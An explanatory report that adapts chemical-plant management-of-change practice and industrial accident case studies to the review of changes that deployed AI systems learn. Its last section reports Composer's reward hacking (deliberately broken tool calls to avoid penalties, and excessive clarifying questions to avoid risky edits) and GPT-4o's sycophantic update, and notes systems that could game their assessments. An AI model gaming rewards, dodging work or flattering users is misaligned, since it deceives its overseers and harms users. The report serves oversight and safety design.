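# Reviewing what a deployed AI system has learned before the change takes effect

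## Management of change, and AI systems that keep learning after release

Management of change is a written procedure for reviewing and authorising changes to a hazardous process before anyone makes them. Chemical plants use it because a different gasket, a hotter reactor or a new cleaning routine can make a safe process dangerous. In the United States, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires it under paragraph (l) of its regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119).

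Some AI systems pose a related problem because they keep changing after release. They retrain on live use, store lessons in memory, or rewrite their own instructions and code. A learned change is a lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its own experience rather than a developer's edit. A plant manager can refuse to start a modified reactor until somebody has checked it. Whether the operator of a learning AI system can do the same depends on where the system stores what it learns and whether it can act on a lesson as soon as it stores it.

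### What the chemical plant rule requires

The regulation took effect on 26 May 1992. It applies to processes that involve at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one location, with exceptions such as retail premises and oil and gas drilling. In the notice that published the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA explained that it gave change its own paragraph because many of the incidents it had reviewed followed a change to the process, including the 1974 Flixborough explosion in England.

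OSHA requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facilities that affect the process. It added "procedures" to this list late, after agreeing with an objection from Air Products and Chemicals, an industrial gas company. The company had said that the draft dealt only with physical changes, and argued that a new way of operating the plant deserved the same scrutiny as new piping. A plant that changes only its written instructions therefore still has to review the change. This precedent is relevant when an AI system's instructions change.

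The regulation exempts one kind of change from review, the replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The oil company Exxon supplied almost exactly that wording, and warned that the term does not mean the same brand and model number. A pump from another maker can therefore be installed without a change review if it meets the specification for that position, but a brass valve of the same size and shape as the old one may not qualify if the specification calls for steel. The exemption depends on a written specification, because without one there is nothing to compare the new part with.

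Before making any other change, the employer must settle five matters:

- the technical basis, meaning why the change should work;
- its effect on safety and health;
- what has to change in the operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

OSHA also advises employers on managing change in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*. The agency blames temporary changes for a number of catastrophes. A temporary fix with no end date tends to become permanent, so OSHA advises setting a time limit and checking that the plant has returned to its original state. The guidelines also let employers match the review to the change. An authorised person with a checklist can clear a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a formal hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety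 departments.

The employer must then inform and train everyone whose job the change affects, including contractors and maintenance crews. Several commenters wanted to limit this duty to the people who run the process, but OSHA refused, reasoning that a mechanic who has not heard about a change may cause an accident by working as before. OSHA did give way on timing, requiring training before start-up rather than before the employer implements the change, as the draft had. A crew may therefore build the new pipework during the training, as long as the process stays shut down.

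Paragraph (i) requires a pre-startup safety review for new plants, and for modified plants when the modification is significant enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the construction matches the design, that adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, that the staff have finished their training, and that a modified plant has met the management of change requirements. The employer must also update the safety information and procedures on file, so that the next reviewer has an accurate description of the current plant. A modified plant can therefore sit finished but idle before the change is put into use, an interval that many learning systems lack.

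### Where an AI system stores what it learns

Large language models are largely static once deployed, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers. The rest of the agent, meaning the stored notes, tools and programs that let a model carry out tasks, changes more often. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen coding products with a documented way of keeping what they learn. Thirteen keep memories, skills or similar material, and three can change the software that runs the agent. None publicly documents changes to the model itself that come from a particular customer's code. However, companies do retrain their models on use pooled across customers, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor have released new versions on a cycle of about five hours.

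Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They usually change slowly because a company gathers many sessions before it trains. It then saves the result as a checkpoint, a version of the weights that it can release or restore. People cannot read the difference between two checkpoints as they would the edits to a document. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that explaining why two checkpoints behave differently can take controlled experiments. The operator can easily undo a bad change by restoring the old checkpoint, but Zhou and colleagues note that this also removes every other change in the same bundle.

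Memory and written rules sit outside the model, mostly as text: a user's preferences, facts about a code repository, lessons from a failed attempt, or reusable procedures known as skills. An agent can write an entry in the middle of a session and act on it almost at once. A single entry is easy to handle because a person can read, edit or delete it, but entries pile up until users lose track of them. Wei and colleagues describe temporary workarounds that turn into standing rules, the same failure that OSHA warned plants about. Lessons also influence later lessons. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues in which removing the original harmful skills could recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills had already inherited the errors. Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on how to repair entries that inherit errors in this way.

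An agent can also write itself new tools or revise its harness, the software that controls what information the model receives, which tools it can call and when it stops. Live-SWE-agent, a research system, writes small utilities while it is still working on a bug, whereas a change to the harness usually waits for evidence from several tasks. Programmers can read the code, compare versions line by line and restore the old one, but it is harder to see which tasks an edit will affect. A misleading memory affects the tasks that retrieve it, but Zhou and colleagues observe that a changed rule about when to stop, or what to check, may affect every task that uses the harness.

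The main argument for reviewing a learned change before it takes effect is that rollback restores a system's configuration but cannot reverse its external actions, a point Lonkar (2026) stresses in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Wei and colleagues give physical examples, noting that an operator can return a robot to its previous software but cannot reverse the wear on a part or the injury to a bystander. Much the same is true of an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a customer's records.

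### When nobody proposes the change

Paragraph (l) ties both the technical basis and the authorisation to a "proposed change". For example, someone who wants a different catalyst fills in a form and waits for approval. The form gives the reviewer a specific change to examine, a deadline and a person to question. Plants also change without a form, so OSHA tells employers in its guidelines to set up ways of detecting changes. Even those changes are made by someone who could have asked first.

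A learning system may offer none of this. An agent may write a lesson into its memory, which the next session loads without anyone having proposed the change. An operator may also feed each batch of user feedback straight into the weights of the model that serves the public. In both cases, the change is in force as soon as it exists, so there is no pending change to attach a form to. The operator also cannot assume that the lessons are sound. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which, in 15 of 60 runs, agents acquired permanent rules against failures that had never happened.

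So the operator has to make time for review between the proposal of a change and its adoption. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four events: the system observes something, proposes an update, adopts it, and reuses it later. For example, an agent may see a compiler error, propose a new tool after several failed commands, adopt the tool once it has passed some tests, and use it again weeks later in another project. Nothing guarantees any time between these events, and in a system without controls the proposal and the adoption are one step. Review takes the form of a gate, a step outside the learning system's reach that decides whether a proposed change takes effect. In the survey's notation, where *z* is the system's stored state and *u* is the candidate update, the next state is Apply(*z*, *u*) if the gate returns 1 and *z* otherwise.

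The method for keeping a change out of live use depends on where the change is stored. For weights, the operator trains a copy and keeps serving the old checkpoint. For memory, the agent writes candidate entries to a holding area that live sessions do not load. For code, the agent edits a separate version. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes the full sequence for code. The system builds a candidate harness, checks that it can run and record its own actions, screens it on tasks related to the proposed edits, and then makes fresh repeated runs on a full development set. It publishes the candidate only if the records are valid, no run is missing, and the overall pass rate beats the comparison baseline.

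A gate can also stand later, between storage and use. Chen and colleagues separate permission to store something from what they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. A system may keep a document without having permission to treat it as an instruction. Existing products divide along these lines, by Zhou and colleagues' account:

- Google's Gemini CLI never applies a memory or skill that it has extracted automatically until the user approves it.
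- GitHub Copilot stores facts about a repository and checks each one before using it.
- Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory for a repository directly, and leaves it open for the user to inspect and edit.

Only the Gemini arrangement is management of change in the sense used in industrial plants. Copilot's check suits facts that software can compare with the current code, and would be less useful for lessons about how to do a job. Claude Code's arrangement depends on someone checking afterwards.

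Some designers deliberately put use before testing. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), a new capability must first pass structural checks, such as whether it loads properly. It may then go live provisionally before anyone has evaluated how well it does its job, and whether the agent keeps it depends on evidence from its use. Waiting for an evaluation would delay a useful lesson and could lose details of the situation that produced it. Zhou and colleagues accept provisional adoption during a task if the update is narrow in scope and its effects are reversible. An agent that only drafts text can easily meet that condition, but one that sends messages or runs commands on a live server often can't, and the plant order of testing before use is then safer.

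The gate is worth little if the learning system can rewrite it. Wei and colleagues let a system revise its own internal checks but prevent it from editing the final assessment, including the records that determine the result. Lonkar makes the same division and also requires the operator to freeze the candidate before drawing the test cases, and to use cases that played no part in building it. Some requirements, such as limits on which tools and data the agent may use, are absolute, so a high score elsewhere cannot make up for failing them. Lonkar has tried the statistics only in simulation, not on a working agent. Wei and colleagues concede that a system can still learn to game an assessment it cannot alter.

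Once a candidate is waiting at a gate, a reviewer can ask the plant's five questions about it. An *AgentEvolver* proposal already identifies a need, the current limitation and the observations that reveal it, which is a fair start on a technical basis. An expiry date on a memory entry would answer the question of duration. The questions are harder to answer for weights, because a checkpoint trained on thousands of sessions has no single reason behind it. Its technical basis can only be a description of the training data and the reward, and nearly all the evidence about its safety has to come from tests. Frequent releases also make review difficult. A hypothetical coding assistant that releases a new checkpoint every five hours would average 4.8 a day, and answering the five questions for each would require 24 written answers a day, in addition to any for memory entries.

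### The steps in order

Adapted to a system that learns, change review has five steps.

1. Classify. The operator decides in advance which learned changes need review and which count as replacements in kind. A novel strategy, meaning a way of reaching a goal that the system did not use when its operator last approved it, is an obvious candidate for review.
2. Detect. Monitoring software measures the system's behaviour and raises a flag, a signal that the behaviour has changed enough to need attention. This does the job of the plant engineer who fills in the form.
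3. Hold and test. The gate keeps the new version out of service while the operator tries it out. One method is replay, which means running recorded past cases again under the proposed change and comparing the results. Another is shadow running, in which the new version processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.
4. Review. A person with the authority to refuse looks at the evidence and settles the five matters. If the answer is yes, a staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens the share if no harm appears.
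5. Check for drift. Drift is a large change in behaviour built up from steps that are each too small to raise a flag. To catch it, the operator goes back at intervals to the approved baseline, the last version that received a full review, and compares the current version with that one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

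## How change reviews failed in industrial accidents

Accidents caused by badly managed change continued after the 1992 rule. Of six well-documented cases, five came after it and one, the Flixborough explosion of 1974, came before. The five later accidents happened at American plants between 1998 and 2015, and in each of them a change was not reviewed or the review failed. The official accounts of those five come from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce.

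### A change that nobody recognised: Equilon, 1998

A coking unit turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter fuels and leaves behind coke, a coal-like solid that collects in drums several storeys high. At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, crews normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before they opened it. On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power, which stopped the steam supply when one drum was only about 7% full. Power came back after two hours, but steam took another ten. By then the tarry oil in the feed pipe had started to solidify, and the crew could not get steam into the drum by the usual route.

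The CSB's *Management of Change*, a safety bulletin from August 2001, reports that the supervisor remembered an incident in 1996, when workers had put water into a partly filled drum and a torrent of water, oil and coke had poured out when they opened it. He told the night shift to add no water and to let the drum stand. The next morning he and the operators found that the exposed part of the bottom flange felt cool. Sensors on the drum's outer surface read about 230°F, against 800°F for a typical full drum. At a meeting with no engineer present, they concluded that they could safely open the drum after injecting some steam.

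Only the material next to the drum's wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to keep breaking down the oil, and a pocket of hot, pressurised vapour and liquid had built up inside. A heat transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but it had stood for only about 37 hours. When an operator lowered the bottom cover, vapour escaped and caught fire, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

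The crew kept the number of people near the drum to a minimum, and the workers removing the bolts wore breathing apparatus in case the weak steam flow had left toxic compounds behind. These precautions addressed the wrong hazard, and nothing in the refinery's rules prompted the crew to call someone who could do the calculation. After the 1996 incident, an internal team had recommended a written procedure for cooling and emptying partly filled drums, but nobody finished it.

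The CSB drew the general lesson from this that deviations from normal operation count as changes. Some companies reviewed new equipment and physical alterations but not unusual situations or improvised ways of working. The agency advised them to set safe limits for each task and train staff to recognise when they had gone outside those limits, so that managers could bring in the right specialists. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, had already advised plants in 1989 to review any planned departure from procedure, including the reasons for it, its hazards and how long it would last.

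The same advice applies to an AI agent that tries another method when its normal one is blocked. If the new method works and the agent stores it, the improvisation becomes a learned change. A review that covers only new checkpoints and code edits would miss it.

### A test that did not match the plant: CONDEA Vista, 1998

CONDEA Vista made a detergent ingredient in Baltimore, using aluminium chloride as a catalyst. About three months before the accident, the plant switched from adding the catalyst directly to adding powdered aluminium, which formed aluminium chloride inside the reactor. The powder was denser than the old catalyst. This, together with some early overfeeding, overtaxed the mixer, and sludge settled at the bottom and plugged the outlet. The plant then needed a second change to clear the sludge.

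A chemist tested water on a sample of the sludge in the laboratory. The mixture gave off heat and a white gas, but he decided that water would be suitable anyway. He and an engineer recommended adding eight parts of water to one of solids as fast as possible, so that the surplus water would absorb the heat. In the laboratory, the quantities were small and the gas could escape freely, but the reactor held far more sludge in a much more confined space. The method was safe only if the water was added quickly and without a break.

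The temperature reading rose by 5 to 10°C after workers added the water, then levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home. The sensor sat in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it was a poor guide to the temperature in the reactor. The plan for that evening then changed again when the day shift supervisor suggested a short burst of steam at the bottom outlet and the process supervisor agreed by telephone. The day shift left a one-line instruction to clear the plug with steam, which the night supervisor took to mean continuous steam. Minutes after an operator turned it on, the steam reacted with the aluminium and the catalyst residue, and the reactor exploded. The accident, on 13 October 1998, injured four people and caused an estimated $13 million of damage.

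The test left out conditions that mattered in the reactor, and the instruction left out a limit its writers took for granted. AI operators can make both mistakes. For instance, replay cannot show what an email from the new version would have caused, because nobody receives it. A short note in an agent's memory may record a useful action but omit the limits that made it safe.

The CSB thought an approval step might have caught the faults, because a technical manager would have had to read the plan first. It also pointed out that neither Equilon nor CONDEA Vista faced an emergency that required a quick decision, so both had time to investigate further.

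### Nobody qualified to review the design: Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in England, made a raw material for nylon. As part of the process, the plant pumped cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, through six reactors at about 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. In March 1974 the company found a crack in the fifth reactor. It removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe fitted with flexible metal bellows at the joints.

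The plant built this bypass without engineering drawings or calculations, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The acting chief mechanical engineer who signed it off lacked the qualifications and experience for the post. No one pressure-tested the finished pipework, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) records in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*.

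The bypass ran for about two months. On Saturday 1 June, a cloud of escaped cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day. The court of inquiry considered whether a smaller pipe had failed first, but concluded that the rupture of the bypass was the most likely cause. Later calculations, described by The Chemical Engineer (2024), IChemE's magazine, showed that the bypass could withstand normal operation, at about 8.6 bar, but that the bellows would very probably buckle and fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. Two months without trouble were therefore little evidence of how the bypass would behave when the pressure rose.

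*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the court's report, explains why nobody stopped the work. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and Nypro had not replaced him. His departure left the site without a mechanical engineer who had the qualifications, status or authority to deal with a novel problem and insist on the necessary measures. A colleague with an electrical qualification was coordinating the department, and the court thought Nypro should not have given him that job even for a short time. The company knew its engineering organisation was weak and had already asked for outside advice on reorganising it.

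The requirement for authority is as important as the one for qualifications. A reviewer who understands a change but cannot stop it is only an adviser, and so are an AI company's safety staff if a product manager can release a new version over their objections. Qualifications also have to match the change. A programmer may be able to judge a tool that an agent has written for itself but not to predict what a new checkpoint will do.

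Before the bypass, workers at the plant had already improvised by spraying cooling water onto the outside of a reactor to deal with a small leak (Mundy, 2024, *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*). The water contained a chemical additive, and the court later listed nitrate stress corrosion, which cracks steel, among its general lessons. Spraying water on a leak hardly looks like an engineering change, so a plant needs someone who knows when to question it.

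### A review that came after start-up: Williams Geismar, 2013

At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, two heat exchangers called reboilers heated a column that separated propylene from propane. Hot water ran through tubes in each reboiler and boiled the propane around them. Both reboilers originally ran all the time, so the plant had to stop the column to clean them. Each had an open path to a pressure relief valve on top of the column. In 2000 management approved $270,000 for new valves on six exchangers, including these two. The valves let crews clean one reboiler while the other ran, but closing a reboiler's valves cut it off from the relief valve.

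The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) reports that Williams installed new valves during a shutdown from 4 January to 20 February 2001 and carried out its pre-startup safety review on 1 February. Williams did not begin the management of change review until 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves, and approved it on 6 April. The CSB concluded that Williams was using the review to satisfy a regulation rather than to find hazards.

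The review was poorly done as well as poorly timed. Department managers filled in a checklist by ticking "yes", "no" or "n/a". They answered that nobody needed to lock the valves open, that a formal hazard analysis was unnecessary, and that the existing operating procedures were adequate. The relevant procedure was a generic one from 1996 that assumed the opposite layout, with the process fluid inside the tubes. Management approved the pre-startup form even though reviewers had left the questions about hazard analysis, operator training and pressure relief blank.

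An earlier review might not have prevented the accident. Reviewing a change before start-up gives a company the chance to act on any problems the reviewers find, but does not make them better at finding problems. The CSB argues that a formal hazard analysis would have been the best opportunity to find this one, but Williams had done such an analysis for that part of the plant in 2001. The team considered what would happen if someone closed the valves at the wrong time, and identified only a minor process upset.

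A second team did notice the danger in 2006 and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Williams marked the work complete in January 2010 but had locked open only the outlet valve on the reboiler in use. The next team, in 2011, relied on the record without checking the equipment and listed both reboilers as protected.

On 13 June 2013, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot water valves on the idle reboiler. Liquid propane had collected inside it over the previous 16 months. The trapped propane expanded, and the reboiler burst about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

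An agent that writes lessons straight into live memory and leaves the user to inspect them later makes the change before the review, as Williams did in 2001. The false entry from 2010 suggests that an operator who has rejected or corrected a learned change should also confirm that the running system no longer uses the old version, because a note saying that somebody fixed it is weaker evidence.

### Required work left unfinished: BP Texas City, 2005

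On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, which had a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a March 2025 digest from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), records that all of the dead were in or around nine contractors' trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the unit. BP had put the trailers there for convenience during the work. The refinery's change procedures covered where trailers were placed, but the CSB found problems in how BP had applied them.

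Contractors were working in the trailers beside a unit whose safety check was still unfinished. The CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces that check over twelve years. A 1993 hazard analysis had called for a review of whether the unit's relief valves were the right size. A contractor had studied several of the pipes leading into the blowdown drum, but not the one from the tower. In March 1994 a refinery engineer read the study and wrongly concluded that it covered all the pipes, and the refinery closed the item on that basis. A 2003 analysis again called for a review of the relief valves, with a target date of 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

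The delay also affected a decision in 2002, when a project team considered sending the drum's discharge to a flare, which burns off escaping gas. The team did not choose this option because the study of the relief valves and pipes, which budget cuts had postponed, was out of date. A reviewer's condition on a change gives no protection until someone meets it, so the change has to wait. For an AI system, the gate should stay closed while a required test is outstanding, even if the operator has set a date for the test.

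The refinery had also replaced the drum and stack in 1997, when it still belonged to Amoco, which later merged with BP. Amoco's policy, which BP adopted, required a switch to a flare or a closed system when a unit underwent major modification, and the CSB considered this replacement a major modification. After the accident, BP managers said that the 1997 project had been a replacement in kind. The policy contained no exemption for replacements in kind, and the CSB found no record that anyone had ever relied on one. An operator who wants to exempt some learned changes from review can avoid such disputes by recording each exemption, and the specification that justifies it, when the change is made.

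The CSB also found a gap in OSHA's rule itself. BP had cut budgets and staff without a change review, and the rule did not require one for such cuts. The CSB concluded that assessing them would have made the disaster less likely, and it asked OSHA to extend the rule to mergers, staffing levels and budget cuts. In March 2025 it still rated OSHA's response as unacceptable. An AI company could similarly weaken its own reviews without altering the AI system, for instance by halving the number of reviewers.

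### An old permission used again: ExxonMobil Torrance, 2015

On 16 February 2015, ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had to put its gasoline-making cracking unit on standby because a machine called the expander was vibrating. Managers wanted to open the expander to find out why it would not restart. Two barriers were supposed to keep oil vapour in one part of the unit away from air in another. One was a layer of catalyst powder on a closed valve. The other was steam, which kept the pressure in the reactor above that in the neighbouring distillation column. An electrostatic precipitator on the air side, a dust filter that produces sparks in normal use, stayed switched on during standby.

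The piping did not allow the crew to isolate the expander as company rules required. Engineers had written a variance, a permission to depart from the usual procedure, for the same job in 2012, and the job had gone well. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) found that a manager took the old variance to five others, one at a time, for approval. They held no formal meeting about whether it was still valid, and none of them considered whether the unit's condition had changed.

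The valve that was supposed to hold the catalyst could no longer do so, because it had worn away during six years of service. The company's maintenance document assumed four to five years between overhauls. A leaking heat exchanger had also roughly doubled the pressure in the column. In 2012 the crew had reduced one of the main steam flows to about 6,500 pounds an hour without harm. In 2015 they reduced it only to about 7,500, but the reactor pressure fell too low. Oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded on the morning of 18 February. Nobody died, but a large piece of debris nearly hit tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical.

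The variance was weak from the start. It set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, which nobody had worked out by analysis. The engineers who prepared it had agreed that the job needed both a closed valve and a buildup of catalyst on top of it as barriers, but the document required the closed valve without mentioning the catalyst. In 2012 the catalyst happened to be there, so the omission did no harm.

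Some staff had doubts. On the morning of the accident, steam was leaking from an open pipe joint, a sign that the valve was not sealing. A manager wrote in his meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but the work continued. The engineers had not checked the minimum steam flow figure, yet an operator later told the CSB that when he asked whether it should be much higher, his supervisor replied, "No, the engineers have looked at it."

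After the accident, the CSB recommended that ExxonMobil have a team, including an experienced operator and a safety representative, review each proposed variance. If the team could not agree that the work was safe, a more senior manager would decide. The CSB's report also advises companies to check that the conditions and technical assumptions behind an old variance still hold before using it again.

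Skills stored by an AI agent need the same check. A procedure for clearing old files may be harmless in a test folder but destructive in a folder that holds the only copy of a customer's files. If the agent saves the conditions under which the procedure was approved along with its steps, software can compare them with the current task before the agent uses the skill. Without those conditions, a reviewer cannot tell when the approval stops being valid.

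### How far the comparison goes

These cases do not show how often change review works, because investigators study accidents, and a review that stops a bad modification leaves no accident to study. Measuring how well review works would require other data, such as the number of hazards that reviewers catch, or accident rates at similar plants with stronger and weaker procedures. The CSB's statements that a proper review could have prevented an accident are expert judgements made with knowledge of the outcome. Most of the accidents also had several causes. The Torrance report lists eight, and the CSB warns that safety bulletins like the one on Equilon and CONDEA Vista do not cover every cause.

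AI systems also differ from chemical plants in ways that affect the review. A standard calculation would have revealed the danger at Equilon, but no comparable formula predicts what a new checkpoint will do. However, an AI operator can copy the system and test a change thousands of times before release, which no refinery can do with a coke drum. The accidents are therefore more useful for suggesting questions for reviewers to ask than for estimating how much safer review would make a learning system.

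| Accident | What went wrong | Question for the reviewer of a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Equilon, 1998 | The crew did not treat an improvised method as a change | Has the system started to reach its goals in a new way, even though nobody has edited it? |
| CONDEA Vista, 1998 | The test left out important conditions, and the instruction left out a limit | How does the test differ from live use, and does the stored lesson include its limits? |
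| Flixborough, 1974 | Nobody on site had the skill and authority to review the design | Can the reviewer judge this kind of change, and refuse it? |
| Williams Geismar, 2013 | The review began after the change was in use, and missed the hazard | Can the change affect anyone before the review is finished? |
| BP Texas City, 2005 | People worked beside the unit while a required safety check was unfinished | Has the operator met every condition of approval, and verified it? |
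| ExxonMobil Torrance, 2015 | Managers reused an old permission after conditions had changed | What did the earlier approval assume, and is it still true? |

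## What AI systems have learned or changed without approval

Most public evidence about unapproved changes in AI systems comes from the companies that run them, which decide what to publish, and from researchers who set up experiments, rather than from independent accident investigators. Two of the best-documented cases involve live products: Composer, a coding model that retrains on its users' reactions, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 using ratings from ChatGPT users. Three others are experiments, which show what can happen under conditions the researchers arranged but give little idea of how often it happens in real products.

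### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor. Its developers train it mainly in simulated coding environments. They can simulate a computer fairly well but not the person using it, so they also train Composer on real sessions. The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or reward, and less likely to repeat behaviour that earned a low one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the loop in March 2026:

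1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond.
2. Software turns those responses into rewards, using billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each cycle.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
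5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short because training works best on data from the same version of the model. Older data make learning harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Holding every checkpoint for a day of review would therefore take up reviewers' time and also force the operator to pause training or use older data.

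The loop seems to have improved the product. In tests comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The evaluation suites in step 4 can also block a checkpoint's release, but Jackson and colleagues do not mention anyone examining what each checkpoint has learned before it is released.

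### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two habits its developers did not want. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend.

Cursor's model Composer makes tool calls, which are requests for other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

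Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1 (these are not Cursor's real values), and the model succeeds with probability *p*. A genuine attempt then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative whenever *p* is less than one half. A broken call scored 0, so the model had an incentive to make one on any task it had less than an even chance of completing. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a genuine attempt scores higher on average for any task the model has some chance of completing.

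The second habit Composer developed was putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions the model had already asked. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

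The question-asking habit would be harder for a reviewer to recognise than broken tool calls, which are always faults. Good programmers often ask clarifying questions, so a reviewer reading a single session could not tell whether Composer's questions were warranted or a way to avoid work. The evidence was how often it asked them across many sessions. A review of novel strategies therefore has to include familiar actions that the system has started to use much more often or for a different purpose.

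### Which exploits users would miss

Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with when a model serves real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users will object because they have work to finish, so on this view each attempted hack becomes a bug report that the developers can use to improve the training system.

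This is plausible for failures that users can see and that matter to them at once. If a model learned to write code that passed a simulated test but crashed on a real computer, programmers would soon complain. But Cursor's argument assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", and reward hacking happens when the reward fails to do so.

Cursor's examples do not support the argument very well either. Monitoring exposed the question-asking, and Jackson and colleagues do not credit user complaints. When tool calls broke, users may well have noticed that their tasks had failed, but Cursor was discarding the examples that contained the evidence. A user's dissatisfaction only helps if the complaint reaches people or software that can act on it.

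Users are likely to miss a change that is small for each of them. If a hypothetical coding assistant went from editing files in 60% of its sessions to 55%, a programmer with ten sessions a week would see one fewer session with an edit every two weeks, which hardly anyone would report. Across 100,000 sessions, the operator would count 5,000 fewer with edits, a drop that statistical monitoring can detect.

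They will also miss harm that appears late. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds it, the faulty code stays in the user's files and counts as a success on measures such as how often edits persist. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge finished work.

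Even when users notice a problem, they can report it only after they have received the faulty version. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many checkpoints had either habit or how many customers encountered them. The harm was probably small in these two cases, since a broken tool call or an unnecessary question mostly wastes time.

### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

Users may also reward behaviour that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

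OpenAI's staff built, tested and released this update, so it was a developer's edit rather than a learned change. It matters for change review because nobody at OpenAI had asked for the sycophancy. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

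OpenAI reviewed the new version of GPT-4o before release, and most of the evidence favoured releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its deployment process did not include a test for sycophancy.

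OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call". The testers could advise against the release but not block it. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users, and the company had treated the model's general behaviour less formally.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed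 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

This case is evidence both for and against Cursor's argument. Real users helped expose the problem within days, but OpenAI had released the model because real users in the trial approved of it. People can judge whether an answer pleases them much more easily than whether it is good for them, especially within a single conversation.

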